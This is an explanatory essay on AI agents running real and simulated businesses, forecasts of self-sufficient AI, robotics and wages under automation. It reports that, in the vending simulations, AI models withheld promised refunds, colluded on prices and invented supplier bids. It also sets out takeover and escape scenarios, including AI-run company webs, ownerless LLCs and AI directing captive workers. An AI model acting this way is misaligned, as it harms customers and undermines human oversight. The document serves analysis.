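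An early Bloomberg account, cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, put the loss at about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. After four months it had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on the *New York Times*. At that rate the original $100,000 would last less than seven months, although some of the early spending must have been on setup. Rent for the full lease is $270,000, so the shop can last that long only if it starts making money or the founders keep funding it.

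Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, and it has had similar trouble. By early May it had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, repeats a story that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, then dropped the idea after they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

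Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). Andon Market's first dismissal doesn't fit that description well, because people prompted and approved the AI manager's decision. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The manager, Luna, had written an attendance policy months earlier and forgotten it. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs noticed the problem and told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

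By the removal test, these businesses still depend wholly on people, because without them nobody would unlock the door or make the coffee. The agents are easier to do without, since a competent human manager could probably run the shop better than Luna does. Kaia Rivera, who works for Luna, told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss". But it is hard for anyone to make money from a small boutique, and Andon Labs chose these businesses to find out where agents fail.

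### A year of selling snacks

Simulations allow more repetitions. Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Petersson, introduced theirs in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs an imaginary vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep track of the business for months, and its performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

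Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. The figures for the models come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*:

| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
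| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

Opus 5 earned its total while competing with machines run by other models, so the rows may not be exactly comparable. The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, but no person is reported to have earned that much. The scores are still rising quickly, and other groups have built harder settings. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of a supermarket and of four online shops that share a warehouse.

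The better models also cheated more. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then withheld it because every dollar mattered. It also agreed with a rival machine to fix the price of bottled water. Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Luna, by contrast, approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. All three had instructions to make money. With better agents, a business may therefore no longer need people to keep it from being too generous, but it may have a greater need for someone to protect its customers.

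### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described what might happen if agents like these became good enough that human managers were a handicap. He called the result a production web in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*.

The shift to AI-run companies starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and let it do so. Companies that automate their management, up to the chief executive, negotiate faster and make more deals, so their competitors copy them or lose business. The automated companies then trade more and more with one another, because dealing with humans is slower. Once they include mines, builders, power suppliers and factories whose robots can make almost anything, they can operate without buying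 from anyone outside the group. This is closure in the sense of NASA's lunar factory, achieved by a group of companies instead of a single machine.

More software takes over the engineering, and the remaining workers leave with generous pensions. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay one another in digital currencies that auditors can't easily follow. Meanwhile, people receive plentiful cheap goods. A regulator would struggle to prove harm, since the main test in US competition law is whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether they are serving people or only keeping them quiet. When the companies no longer need customers or permission, less of what they make goes to people. Eventually the companies use up land, water and air that people need to live.

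People's share of output can shrink without any company intending it. Suppose two companies each produce 100 units a year, and every unit a company reinvests adds 0.4 units to its output the next year. One sells 75% of its output to people and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 10% a year. The other sells 25% and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 30%. After ten years the first produces about 259 units a year and the second about 1,379. People then receive about 539 units a year instead of 100, but their share of all output has fallen from a half to a third. A company that sold nothing to people would grow faster still. Each company has only chosen how much to reinvest, and people have had little reason to object because they have become better off every year.

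Critch argues that replacing any one company wouldn't help, because another would take its place and do the same. But companies have owners who want to spend their profits. If management software reliably did what owners wanted, they could order it to pay higher dividends, and the web of companies would serve them, though perhaps nobody else. Critch's story therefore depends on the software's aims differing from the owners' in ways they don't notice until it is too late. He supposes that the software picked up its aims when developers trained it on successful business practice. The chocolate bar makes this easier to believe, because an agent told to make money did so in a way that few shopkeepers would endorse. The story also depends on companies closing the gap in parts such as chips, which no group of automated companies has come near doing.

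In the first scenario of a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), machines become customers too. People come to see humanoid robots as friends, and some jurisdictions grant the robots rights comparable to people's. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons with their own earnings. They quickly become the main producers and consumers of goods, and most of the stock market consists of industries in which robots serve robots. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they are now a minority of both consumers and voters, and most of them starve.

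Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility people can prevent, and its dates are hard to take seriously as a forecast. The story is useful because it shows when people lose their protection. In the 2021 story people still own the companies on paper, but in the 2025 story robots can own things themselves. Falling wages could also leave people with less to spend, but the robots' wealth depends on legislators deciding to recognise them as persons.

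### The human being whom the law requires

A company is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court, so an agent that controls a company can do these things through it without having any rights of its own. Lawmakers have restricted this by requiring companies to have human directors. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows other companies to fill the remaining seats.

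Those rules don't cover every kind of business. A US limited liability company, or LLC, needs no board of directors. It has members in place of shareholders, and they can arrange its affairs largely as they like in a contract called an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in a 2014 article on what he called the zero-member LLC that this freedom would let someone hand a company over to software:

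1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a particular program directs.
3. The person transfers money, and perhaps the program itself, to the company.
4. The person resigns, and the company carries on with no members.

The fourth step seems to conflict with a model statute, adopted by some states, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern replies that this is only a default, which an operating agreement can override. The program would then control a legal person that no human owned. In another version of the scheme, two LLCs become each other's only member, so each has a member but no human owner.

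Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed this reading in 2019, arguing that LLC statutes consistently treat a company as its members' enterprise and that a judge could well refuse to read a default rule as permission for a company nobody owns. Whether Bayern's argument works also depends on the state. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company that loses its last member dissolves unless someone else joins, normally within 90 days. Another practical obstacle is that banks usually want to know which human controls a company before they open an account. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument in 2018 and found it alarming. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because a company can move its registration elsewhere and states compete for the fees. No court is known to have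 settled the question.

Some US states have passed laws against treating AI as a person, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. While they remain in force, these laws would block the step in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario where robots become legal persons. They do much less to prevent Bayern's scheme, which relies on the LLC's legal personhood and doesn't require anyone to recognise the program as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address this scheme more directly, since it would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers.

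A required human director can also be a weak protection, because the person may do nothing except sign. Nominee directors existed long before AI. In 1999 an English court disqualified a resident of the Channel Island of Sark who had held more than 1,300 directorships. He could not have known much about what most of those companies did. An AI-run company could hire someone like him to approve whatever the system proposed.

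Company law forbids directors from simply approving whatever an AI system decides. UK directors must exercise independent judgement, and in 1985 Delaware's highest court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a 20-minute presentation. Delaware's legislature responded the following year by letting corporations excuse their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. A breach has no consequences until someone sues, usually the company itself, its shareholders, or a liquidator after the company has failed. UK law also places duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow, but an AI system can't be one because it is not a person.

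The requirement does give a court someone to question and punish, and it gives one person the formal power to say no. Andon Labs used that power when its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation before dismissing anyone. They could do this because they read Luna's messages and knew the worker. A director of a thousand automated companies would have the same authority but could not use it well. The law can therefore guarantee that someone takes part without guaranteeing that this person has any real control. Requiring a single signature also gives work to very few people.

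### Staff who can say no

Until now, even a director who wanted to break the law has needed other people to help. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, counts this among the "implicit guardrails", the unwritten checks on institutions. Employees can refuse an order, resign, or tell the press, and leaders who expect this often don't give the order. A board also needs employees to report a chief executive's misconduct and to obey the board instead of the executive. Fisher worries that perfectly obedient AI workers would do none of this, which would leave all the power with whoever gives the instructions. His main concern is governments and armies, where losing these checks could lead to tyranny.

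The trials include small examples of the guardrail working. An employee stopped the onion contract, and baristas stopped Mona from exploding eggs. In the simulated vending business, Opus 5 had no colleague to object when it invented its suppliers' bids.

Human staff are not a dependable check either. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests, and its employees kept the secret for years. US researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Outsiders who test what a company produces can therefore partly replace whistleblowers, if the harm leaves a measurable trace.

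AI workers might also refuse orders. Claudius turned down requests for harmful substances even when Anthropic's staff tried to trick it. But copies of one model tend to react alike, whereas human employees have different consciences. Suppose each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of reporting a crime. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If they are copies of a model that all react in the same way, the chance is still 1%. The model's developer also decides what it will refuse, so one company could determine which orders are refused at thousands of others. A model that is too ready to report people could also do harm. Anthropic has found models acting so righteously that they could harm legitimate businesses, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team while it was confused about being human.

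Fisher proposes giving AI to the institutions that are supposed to oversee companies and governments. Legislatures and courts could then inspect far more than their staff can now, with people still making the final decisions. The overseers would need access to the companies' records, which only a law could guarantee. They would also need systems that don't share the faults of the ones they inspect. Seymour Cash was a poor supervisor partly because it was the same model as the shopkeeper.

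The simplest replacement is to keep a few people in jobs where the company can't act without them. Anthropic did this when it gave Claudius no way to pay for stock. Competition works against such jobs, because a company that waits for human approval loses deals to one that doesn't, which is how Critch's web begins. A law that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that stayed within its reach, but it would not make the checks faster. At a minute for each payment, one person can check 480 in an eight-hour day. A company whose agents made 48,000 payments a day would need 100 people to check them all. If it employed only one, 99% of the payments would go through unchecked.

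## The chips, power plants and robots behind AI

A company with no human employees would still run on chips that people made, in buildings that people keep powered and cooled. In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone that would end this dependence, because she found the usual term, "artificial general intelligence", too vague to forecast. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

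Cotra's definition depends on what machines already do as well as what they could do. Suppose an AI system could run a power station through robots, but people still run all the power stations. If everyone died, the system might not be able to build and install its robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition takes actual use into account. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, even with delays from regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks.

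### What the machines would have to do

Some of the work would be urgent and some could wait for years. The times here are rough:

| Work | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|
| Supplying fuel, running power stations and the grid | Data centres shut down within hours or days |
| Repairing buildings, cooling systems and computers | Computers fail over weeks and months |
| Mining pure quartz, making silicon wafers, printing circuits on them with light (lithography) | Growth slows at once, and the AI population dies out over some years as its chips fail |
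| Building and repairing robots | All the other work stops as the robots wear out |

An AI population could grow for a while without new hardware by rewriting its software so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would need more mines, factories and power stations, and in effect the closure that NASA's lunar designers wanted. Cotra adds that the machines would have to replace raw materials that ran short, cope with their own pollution, and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms caused by eruptions on the Sun.

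She chose this milestone partly because it bears on human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could survive without people would also destroy themselves. That dependence protects people only from extinction, since she thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work for them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026). He puts the chance below 10% for the next 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

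Lee bases his argument on machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects that they bring in little money and need people to maintain them.

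Cotra's forecast relies much less on today's robots. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to take over AI research first. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from a tiny fraction of the data that present systems need. Automating physical work would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. If AI research doesn't speed up as she expects, factories and mines would also be automated later than she forecasts.

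They also disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects that software limits them more than hardware does. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware falls short as well, and he allows another 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

### Hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, argues in detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the robots' bodies are a problem. He describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, researchers have numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match and feel how hard her muscles are working, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has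 about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

Brooks argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked so well for speech, pictures and text because engineers already had good ways to record and transmit all three, developed so that people far away could hear, see or read them. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch. The robot makers Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids largely on video of people's hands, which leaves out most of what the hands feel. Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that it may improve markedly.

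A reader of the essay objected that people once said the same about language, yet language models became fluent without seeing or touching the things that words refer to, so a robot might become dexterous from video alone. The same reader conceded that no collection of data on hand movements is nearly as large as the internet. Others suggested different sensors, as some self-driving cars use lasers to make up for what cameras miss. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His 2036 date therefore also depends on nobody building good touch sensors and gathering enough data with them within ten years. He thinks this is unlikely to happen that soon because robotics has moved slowly before. He also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

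In September 2026, Figure published results from trials in which its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour managed 9%. These are the company's own figures, but the large gap suggests that data from people helps robots cope with unfamiliar rooms. The trials provide little evidence about touch. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had already pointed out that folding laundry is forgiving work, because a robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm.

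Robots' poor hands might also matter less than Brooks supposes. Lee doubts Cotra's dates, but he thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### How long a robot lasts

Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Fortune reports an estimate that more than 13,000 were shipped in 2025. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives a different research firm's estimate of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026. That firm expects nearly 60,000 for the whole year and 500,000 in 2030.

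Cotra asked Lee whether a steady trend like this would be worth extrapolating once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. The forecast implies growth of about 70% a year. If that continued after 2030, the total number of humanoids ever built would pass 100 million in about 2039, later than Cotra's date and much earlier than Lee's.

Lee accepted that manufacturing is predictable once it gets going, but said that repair is a separate problem. The number of robots at work settles at

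robots at work = robots built per year × working life in years

If manufacturers build 500,000 robots a year and each works for ten years, 5 million are in service at any time. If each works for only one year, the number is 500,000. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and nobody can replace it cheaply, the number falls below 10,000. A human body, by comparison, lasts for decades and heals cuts.

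Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid robot in California in October 2026. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers could receive some in 2027. *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, in La Opinión, says Elon Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be about a million a year, twice the number forecast for the whole world in 2030. Musk also told investors that growth would be slow and that reliability was still a central obstacle. Tesla is keeping the robots built in 2026 for internal testing and data collection.

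### At work in 2026

The best-documented humanoid robot job so far was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that a Figure humanoid spent 1,250 hours over eleven months, about 26 hours a week, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. It contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes fifteen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. Each load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and more than 98% of attempts succeed. At a 98% success rate, a robot working without a break would fail about once every half-hour, and the fifteen together about once every two minutes. If a person had to correct each failure, it would be a full-time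 job. According to the article, humanoids are at least eight years from doing wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production.

Setting up robots for a job gets quicker with practice. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the Chinese company AgiBot spent about four months getting its first workstation running on one production line, then one to two weeks on each copy. This supports Cotra's view, since a skill that one robot has learned can spread to others far faster than an apprentice learns a trade. But most users are still cautious. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO, which employs more than 150,000 people, plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials go well.

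Factories without staff are much older than these robots. The Japanese company FANUC has run unstaffed shifts since 2001, with robots that reportedly build other robots for up to 30 days before people return to service the machines and bring in parts. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou where humanoids help build humanoids, with a planned capacity of over 10,000 a year. People work there too, and Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that UBTECH has not revealed how much of the work the robots do on their own. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that robots do about half of all tasks at Hyundai's plant in Singapore, and that Samsung intends to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030.

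If its human workers were removed, an almost fully automatic plant would eventually stop producing anything, unlike a fully automatic one.

### The last one per cent

Lee expects most automation to stop just short of doing the whole job. He argues that for most jobs, a machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid robot and can do 90% of the work, as long as a person puts a box of parts beside it. A company can then expand by buying more machines and hiring a few more people, so it has little reason to pay for a robot that does the rest.

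Waymo's driverless taxis show how small the tasks left to people can be. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't move. Fortune reports that Waymo has paid delivery drivers in Atlanta $6.25 to accept the job of closing a door and another $5 to complete it. The taxis also need human help with larger problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for staff in a control centre to confirm what to do. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

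Some of the last one per cent exists because nobody has yet had a good enough reason to get rid of it. An open door is easy to fix, since taxis in Japan have for decades had doors that the driver can close from the front seat. The control-centre requests were also partly a choice, and Waymo responded by changing its software so that its cars could handle blackouts more decisively.

Lee's better examples are jobs scattered across the world, such as climbing poles to replace cables, crawling under buildings, and clearing a fault in a Chilean mine. Each may be rare, but somebody has to be near enough to do it. Cotra responds that general-purpose robots could do these jobs. She expects physical work to follow the same path as mental work, where specialised programs first did arithmetic and chess, and then systems trained on very broad data learned to write essays, code and hold conversations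 at around the same time.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In the most advanced chip plants, overhead carriers already take wafers from machine to machine in sealed boxes, and Lee supposes that most routine tasks are automatic. Like Bainbridge's operators, the people who remain handle the exceptions. Cotra would like somebody to measure how automated the plants are at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

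Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that no manual contains. A delay at TSMC's first plant in Arizona is some evidence for this. In 2023 the company postponed production there, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and planned to send technicians from Taiwan.

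Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on this know-how, because automating such valuable work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. But production time would limit how quickly it could improve. A wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced production line, so the system could make only about four successive attempts a year to fix a fault that shows up only in finished chips. Intelligence alone would not speed up the line, though running many experiments in parallel and testing partly finished wafers would help.

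The first reply depends on automation being profitable, and Lee is less sure of that. Automating a plant would save thousands of salaries, but he doubts it would make the plant run much faster. Cotra thinks the larger gain would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Lee agrees that this would be profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, objected that a chip plant relies on many thousands of other products, whose makers may have much less reason to automate.

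In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that even profitable hardware spreads slowly. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2026 Waymo, the American market leader, had permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. He thinks new technologies take more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. He tells readers who expect AI to be quicker that people always think their own time is different.

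Driverless cars may be a poor guide to chip plants. A chip plant is closed to the public and its owner can redesign it around the machines, whereas driverless cars operate on streets full of strangers and regulators have to approve each service. The comparison works better for power lines and mines, which self-sufficient AI would also need. Robots that build robots could speed up automation, but Epoch AI expects this to matter only once many capable robots are already in use.

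### Without humanoids

Cotra does not think the machines would have to look like people, or even be made of metal. Highly intelligent AI systems might direct people and robots working together in laboratories to produce tiny machines that could copy themselves as bacteria do. These machines would be built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so they would not need materials from a mine in Chile. She finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely.

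Nobody knows how soon anyone could design such a machine. Lee compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in several ways, but they are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. He thinks a clever enough AI would probably find a way eventually, but that it might take decades. Neither he nor Cotra has much evidence, so they disagree mostly about how quickly a mind far better than any human scientist could make discoveries, which makes this the least testable part of Cotra's forecast.

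The robot route is easier to check. Cotra would watch for better robotic hands, faster production, and machines taking over more of the work in chip factories and power plants. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers, even of unimpressive robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments look like the beginning of such a rise, but Musk's remark about reliability suggests that the repair problem remains unsolved.

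### How many people does AI need?

Cotra thinks a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, which means needing no people at all, will probably matter more to governments. She asks how many people it takes to keep the present population of AI systems running. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee agreed. She wants somebody to map every stage of AI production, from the mines to the power stations, count the people it could not do without, and track that number as it falls.

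The count would be complicated. It might have to include farmers, because miners need food. It would also depend on how long the AI systems must last, since they could run for years on existing chips but only for days without electricity.

Still, needing a few thousand workers would be very different from needing tens of millions. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would willingly work for AI systems that were trying to seize power. Those 800,000 or so people worldwide could not staff an industry that needs 30 million workers, but they could staff one that needs 5,000 many times over. Guards could also hold 5,000 people by force at a few sites, whereas nobody could hold 30 million in dozens of countries without others noticing and resisting. When the industry needs millions of workers, an AI takeover needs the cooperation of much of society. Cotra worries that if the industry needs only thousands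 or hundreds, a small group of defectors or captives would be enough.

She finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work with only thousands of people among them. Lee doesn't, because so many of the jobs are scattered, and thinks the number of people would stay in the millions at least.

The workers' skill matters as well as their number. If the last 5,000 were the only people who could repair lithography machines, they could stop chip production by refusing to work, and it would take years to train replacements. If any able-bodied person could do the work with instructions, the AI systems could replace those who refused.

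### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra asked Lee to imagine this second kind of worker, people with no special training who wear head cameras and earpieces while an AI system watches through the cameras and tells them what to do. Lee thinks a whole society could in theory run this way, with an AI making all the important decisions, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He expects it would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would not put up with it.

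The AI system would depend completely on these people for physical work such as mending pumps and loading trucks, but they would have no control over it or its goals. A worker told to tighten a valve might have no idea what the pipe was for. Their only power would be to take out the earpieces, and that would work only if a great many of them did it together, because a system that needs 30 million workers could easily do without any one of them. Organizing this could be difficult, since the system might be the only party in touch with all of them.

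Parts of this arrangement already exist in harmless forms. In *When robot taxis get stuck, a secret army of humans*, Bonos describes a man walking along the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles when a synthetic voice from a stopped Waymo called out, "Please close the right-side rear door, thanks". The man was free to ignore the request. At Hyundai's plant in Singapore, robot dogs have followed workers and filmed their work, while software compared it with a standard and raised an alarm when someone made a mistake.

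Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up, and it uses the recordings to train its Optimus robot. An AI system that directed people through cameras and earpieces would collect the same kind of recording all day from every worker, and would also record the instruction that went with each movement. The workers would be training their own replacements with every job they did, unless Brooks is right that video leaves out what a robot needs to learn to use its hands.

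## Wages when machines can do every job

If machines learned to do every job, many economists would still expect people to find work, based on an argument about trade that David Ricardo published in 1817. In his example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make either wine or cloth. Both countries still gain if Portugal makes the wine and England makes the cloth, because any labour Portugal spends on cloth is labour it can't spend on wine. By this principle, called comparative advantage, machines could be better than people at everything and still leave them the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common comparison of people with ants. Some argue that an AI system would still gain by trading with the ants, because its own time has other uses.

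### Ten minutes of machine time

A machine might be able to fix 60 software bugs or cook 12 meals in an hour, while a person can fix one bug or cook two meals. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to cook one meal it could fix five bugs, whereas the person could fix only half of one. It therefore makes sense for the person to cook. An hour of human cooking saves the machine ten minutes, in which it can fix ten more bugs. Its owner would gain by paying the person anything less than the value of those ten fixes, even though the person could have fixed only one bug in that hour.

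This works only while machine time is scarce. If the owner can cheaply rent another machine, nobody will pay more for the person's hour than ten minutes of that machine would cost. In general,

*w* ≤ *a* × *c*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *a* is the number of machine-hours it takes to do an hour of the person's work, and *c* is the price of a machine-hour. Here *a* is one-sixth, so a machine-hour at $60 allows a wage of up to $10. As computing gets cheaper, the limit falls with it.

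Cheap machines also make cheap goods. If a meal required nothing except machine time, the person's hour could always buy two meals, however low the wage fell in dollars. But food also needs land, and machines can't easily make more of that. Say each meal uses a dollar's worth of land:

| Price of a machine-hour | Highest hourly wage | Price of a meal | Work needed for three meals |
|---|---|---|---|
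| $60 | $10 | $6 | 1.8 hours |
| $6 | $1 | $1.50 | 4.5 hours |
| $0.60 | $0.10 | $1.05 | 31.5 hours |

The person has a comparative advantage in cooking in every row, but in the last row a day's wages don't pay for a day's food. The table also assumes that the price of land stays the same, and the person would be worse off if it rose. It does rise in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, because land is worth more for solar panels to power the machines than for crops.

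### What happened to the horses

The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that as machines replaced horses, there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. By his figures, England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from more than 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

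England's horse population peaked about seventy years after the first steam railways. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but they also brought extra freight, which horses hauled to and from the stations. Anyone studying the effect of engines on horses in 1890 would have had decades of evidence that the two were complements.

The comparison with horses is a better guide to wages than to what would happen to people. A horse's owner decided whether to feed it and whether to breed from it, and kept everything it earned. Unlike horses, people can own shares and live on the dividends, and they can vote to tax the owners of machines. People are also more versatile than horses, which helped them when earlier machines took over particular jobs but would not help against machines that could do every job.

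### Rising wages, then a collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how wages might move from their present level to the limit set by machines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. In their model, work consists of tiny tasks that vary in complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do any task, while machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks are complements, much as a restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up, so a shortage of one task holds back the whole economy.

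One of their examples has ten units of machines and one unit of labour, with tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. Their formulas give the following, where the wage and output with no automation are both 1:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

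Automation helps workers at first. Machines make their own tasks' output plentiful, so the tasks only people can do become scarce and their price rises. But as machines take over more tasks, the same number of workers crowds into fewer of them. When machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, people are no longer scarcer than machines, and an extra worker is worth only as much as an extra machine. By then the wage has fallen 85% from its peak. So even if some work will always be beyond machines, wages hold up only if there is enough of that work to go round.

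Building more machines delays the collapse, because it makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, factories and anything else built to produce more. If the hardest tasks never run out, then with the values they use in their simulations, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, the economy can't build machines fast enough, and wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

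Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow at roughly the same rate. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated. If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

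Limited land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of all income goes to a resource in fixed supply, wages peak after about ten years even at the 1% rate, and after 25 years people are no scarcer than machines. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the value of everyone's work. Korinek and Suh don't model the two effects together.

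### A wage that stops growing

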